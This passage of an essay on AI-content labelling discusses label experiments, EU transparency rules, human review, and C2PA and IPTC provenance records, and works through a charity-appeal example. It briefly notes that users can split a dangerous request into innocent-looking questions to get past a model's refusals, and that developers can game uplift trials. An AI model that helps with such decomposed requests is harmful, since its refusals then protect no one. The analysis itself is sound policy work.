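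Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw no label. In the second experiment, others saw a line under the image stating that it was "generated using artificial intelligence", was "edited or digitally altered", or "could mislead people", or combining one of the first two statements with the third. Participants reported whether they would share the post and then, after an unrelated task, how much they believed its claim.

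Labels reduced belief in both experiments, by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation in the first and a quarter in the second. These effects are modest compared with how widely people's answers varied, which is what a standard deviation measures. In the first experiment, the label about AI reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and a label describing the media as "altered, manipulated, or fabricated" reduced it by 0.27. Labels that mentioned only AI had no clear effect on whether people would share, like or comment on the post.

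Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how much each label helped them understand the content. For understanding how it was made, the AI label scored 3.51, the "altered" label 3.10 and the "could mislead" label 2.61. Surprisingly, the AI label also scored higher than the "could mislead" label for helping people tell whether the content was true or false, at 3.29 against 2.98. Participants treated a label about how content was made as a judgement about its truth as well.

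That inference was correct in these experiments because every image was both AI-generated and misleading. Elsewhere it is often wrong. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate a headline as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI system had written it. They found that this happened because people assume AI did all the work, which makes "AI-generated" a bad label for mixed authorship.

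Other results are less clear. *It Works When It Works* reports two experiments in which labels on political images convinced people that humans had been less involved but did not change how true they thought the images were. The title of *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gives its finding. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes a study in which labels sometimes made false claims more believable and correct science less so. Process labels therefore seem to convey how something was made fairly reliably, but their effect on belief varies with the material. Regulators should not expect the words "AI-generated" to warn people about deception.

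The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) accepts that labels under the AI Act are meant to show where content came from, not whether it is trustworthy. It offers icons reading "AI generated" and "AI modified", because tests in several EU countries found that icons with such words were clearer. "Modified" describes mixed authorship more fairly, but it doesn't tell readers whether AI changed the sky or somebody's face. The code encourages deployers to add that detail in a second layer that readers can open. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* goes further and argues that labels should signal whether a change matters to the audience. The estate agent's label could read "AI removed a pylon from this view", which would tell buyers what changed and why it matters to them.

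### Added capability for harm

Suppose a swindler who speaks no Danish writes a letter asking Danish pensioners for their bank details, and a model translates it. Because the translation is faithful, the EU does not require it to be marked as AI-generated. The swindler wrote every lie himself, but the model helps him rob people he could not have written to without translation. Free translation software has offered the same help for years, so a new model adds little unless it can do more, such as answering the pensioners' replies in convincing Danish at any hour.

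Nobody can tell from a single letter how much capability the AI added, so measuring it takes uplift trials. The trials will still make sense when models improve, but each result goes out of date with the next release, and perhaps sooner as users become more skilled.

Developers usually run the trials, and they can get a reassuring result by recruiting unskilled volunteers, training them badly or stopping early. Users can also hide a dangerous request by splitting it into innocent-looking questions, so that no single answer seems to help with it. This criterion is useful for deciding whether to release a model and what it should refuse, but it doesn't help people decide whether to trust a letter they receive.

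### A named person who reviews and answers for the result

If a veterinary practice publishes a page about painkillers for dogs that a model drafted, owners need to know whether a vet has checked the doses, and it hardly matters who wrote the text. The EU's exception for reviewed text and STOC's requirement that an author explain each paper on video follow this reasoning.

It is easier to check whether a publisher has named someone responsible than whether anyone reviewed a text. Under the *Code of Practice*, publishers without established editorial procedures need a policy that gives the responsible person's name, role and contact details and describes the staff and arrangements for review. They do not have to document the review of each text, which spares them a lot of paperwork but makes it difficult to prove that nobody read a particular page.

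A regulator could still calculate the most time a reviewer could have spent on each page. If one vet signs off 400 pages in an eight-hour day, she spends an average of at most 72 seconds on each, which is not enough to check a table of doses. This problem could get worse as models improve, because drafts will be easier to produce and a reviewer who has found no errors in the last 300 will probably read the next one less carefully.

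The simplest way to cheat is to sign without reading. Another is to name a junior employee or a company with no assets as the signatory, which leaves an injured reader with little recourse. Courts and regulators therefore need to be able to hold responsible whoever benefits from the publication.

Human review works much better as a criterion for written claims than for images or video. An editor who approves a fabricated video of a riot takes responsibility for it, but viewers may still believe the riot happened. The AI Act's review exception accordingly covers text but not deep fakes.

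### A record of how the content was made

Most of these criteria depend on facts that are hard to recover from the finished work. Each tool could instead record what it does as it does it.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta and OpenAI, publishes a free standard for such records. A program that creates or edits a file adds an entry for the operation, calculates a code from the file's contents, and signs the code together with the entries. Any change to the file would change the code, so a reader's software can check the file by repeating the calculation and verifying the signature. In C2PA's example, a newspaper's picture desk crops a photojournalist's photograph and darkens its edges, and the record lists these as two separate actions. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, leaves it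 to others to judge whether a history is good or bad.

The entries also need shared names for where content came from. They use *Digital Source Type*, a vocabulary maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry. The vocabulary has separate terms for media captured from real life, edited by people with non-generative tools, edited using generative AI, and created using generative AI. In September 2024, IPTC retired its term for originals with "minor human edits" in favour of one for human edits of any size, so people using the vocabulary no longer have to decide whether a person's edit was minor.

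The C2PA vocabulary sorts edits partly by the kind of tool, which the US Copyright Office refused to do when deciding who owns a work. This sorting is more defensible here, because software can record which function it ran and the entry doesn't determine anyone's rights. However, Docs.rs' *s2pa 0.1.0*, the documentation for a code library, defines the C2PA action "edited" as one that affects the content's "editorial" meaning, so whoever programs the tool still has to decide which functions do that.

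The *Code of Practice* encourages AI providers to record what their systems did to existing content, such as removing an object, but recommends combining several operations into a single marker for simplicity. That would lose much of the benefit, because readers can judge a picture much better if they know that AI cropped it, recoloured it and removed somebody than if they know only that AI modified it.

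Software that checks a record only extracts what a creator or publisher put there and verifies that nobody has tampered with it, as IPTC (2026) explains in its answers to common questions. It does not detect AI. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide for programmers, adds that trust in the entries depends on whoever signed them. Records keep working as models improve, because a program does not need to recognise AI output to log that it produced some. But an honest record can still mislead. If somebody displayed a fake on a good screen and photographed it with a camera that signs its pictures, the record would correctly state that a camera took the photograph.

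Removing the record is even easier. IPTC describes C2PA metadata as "removable by design" because many legitimate programs drop metadata and forcing them to keep it could cause other problems. A picture stripped of its record looks like one that never had a record. Publishers can hide a watermark in the picture or store a fingerprint calculated from it beforehand, and software can then use either to find the lost record in a registry. Text is harder to protect because words copied from one program to another carry no metadata.

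IPTC hopes that missing metadata will one day be a warning sign, but that day looks distant. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports a survey of images on news sites, in which 15 of 6,845 had the metadata by July 2026. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own site, and one no longer matched its signature because the file was altered after signing. A reader who distrusted every image without metadata would distrust nearly all of these, including almost every genuine photograph.

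Platforms also fail to read some existing records. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) summarises tests that the publication Indicator ran in March. LinkedIn recognised all the AI-generated content from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta, which uses the same vocabulary but stores it in a different part of the file. IPTC recommends that AI companies store the information in both places.

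### One appeal, six criteria

Suppose a European charity that runs village clinics puts an appeal on its website. The page needs a wide picture, but its photographer's picture of a nurse and six patients queuing outside a clinic is upright, so a designer uses AI to extend the background on both sides. A model drafts the text from a field worker's notes, and Maria, the charity's editor, checks and approves it.

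Maria compares the draft with the notes and corrects an error. The model wrote that the clinic treats 212 patients every month, but the field worker had recorded that number in March, during a malaria outbreak. Whether the picture's meaning changed depends on what the model put in the new space. If it added only dry ground and sky, the meaning stays the same, and the European Commission lists filling in pixels to fit a new shape among the edits that need no mark. If it added ten more patients, the appeal would exaggerate the number of people waiting.

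Under American copyright rules, the charity could stop a rival from reusing its photograph, but probably not from copying the added scenery or the sentences Maria left as the model wrote them. The charity probably wouldn't mind, since it wants people to spread the appeal.

The effect on donors is harder to judge. If a main road and a pharmacy lay just outside the original frame and the model filled the space with empty scrubland, donors would think the clinic much more isolated than it is, even though every person in the picture is real. The European Commission expects AI background extensions in product advertisements to have little effect on what people believe, but it is stricter about substantial background edits to journalistic images. The stricter standard seems right here because many people read an appeal as a report, although it is an advertisement. The charity should label the picture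 or, better, fill the sides with plain coloured panels. If the designer had painted the scrubland by hand in ordinary software, donors would be just as mistaken, but the AI Act would not require a label. Only the Digital Services Act could apply to that version, if it appeared on a very large platform.

The appeal doesn't give anyone a new ability to do harm. Someone running a fake charity could use the same tools to make a convincing page in an afternoon, but that is a question for the tools' developers, and studying this charity wouldn't help them answer it.

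Because Maria reviewed the text, the charity does not have to label it, even if the appeal counts as informing the public about health, as long as the charity also names whoever is legally responsible for publishing it. Her review does not remove any duty to label the picture, and she could not have noticed that the pharmacy was missing from it unless the designer showed her the original.

The designer's software could record that the photograph was extended. IPTC's *New digital source type term added to support inpainting* describes a term for AI edits that fill in part of an image or extend it past its edges. But the same term would apply whether the model had added sky or ten patients, so a careful donor would learn that AI had edited the image but not whether the edit should worry her. Publishing the original photograph beside the extended one would help her more, and it costs nothing.

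The line between assistive and generative use would have put the background and the draft in the same category, because the model supplied new content in both. It would not have identified the two things that mattered, a wrong monthly figure and a pharmacy that had disappeared.

### Six tests or a short list

Maria could fairly object that six criteria are a lot to consider for one web page, and that a single line would be easier to apply even if it were sometimes wrong. Nobody has to apply all six, which partly answers her. Copyright examiners deal with expression and developers with added capability, and software can keep most of the records. That leaves a publisher to judge meaning, audience and review, and a charity with one editor would still have to do so without a lawyer.

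The *Code of Practice* lets small organisations keep simpler procedures, but they still have to make the judgements. Signed records are a bigger burden for small organisations. A publisher's certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, according to IPTC, and most of the expense is in fitting the system into a newsroom's work. A folder with the notes, the first draft and the original photograph would give Maria most of the same evidence.

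A short list of exempt operations would save Maria more time. It might include cropping, straightening, small changes to brightness, converting files, and spelling corrections that the writer approves one at a time. Suppose the charity publishes 200 items a year, and 150 of them involve only operations on the list. If checking the list takes ten seconds and a proper assessment takes ten minutes, she would spend under nine hours a year on the task, compared with more than 33 without the list.

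The condition on spelling corrections matters because it lets the writer notice when a grammar check has changed the meaning. It also suggests limiting the list to operations whose results the person can check at a glance. Translation fails that test, since people who need a translation often cannot read the result. The Commission exempted translation from marking after businesses complained, and any official list would attract similar lobbying.

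A list would also need an override, because no operation should be exempt if the publisher knows that the result will mislead people. An editor can hide the pharmacy by cropping a photograph as easily as a model can by painting over it. The override brings back the question about the audience, but it depends only on what Maria knows, not on what she should have foreseen about strangers. She would still need to think about the scrubland and the malaria figures, and those are the items worth spending ten minutes on.
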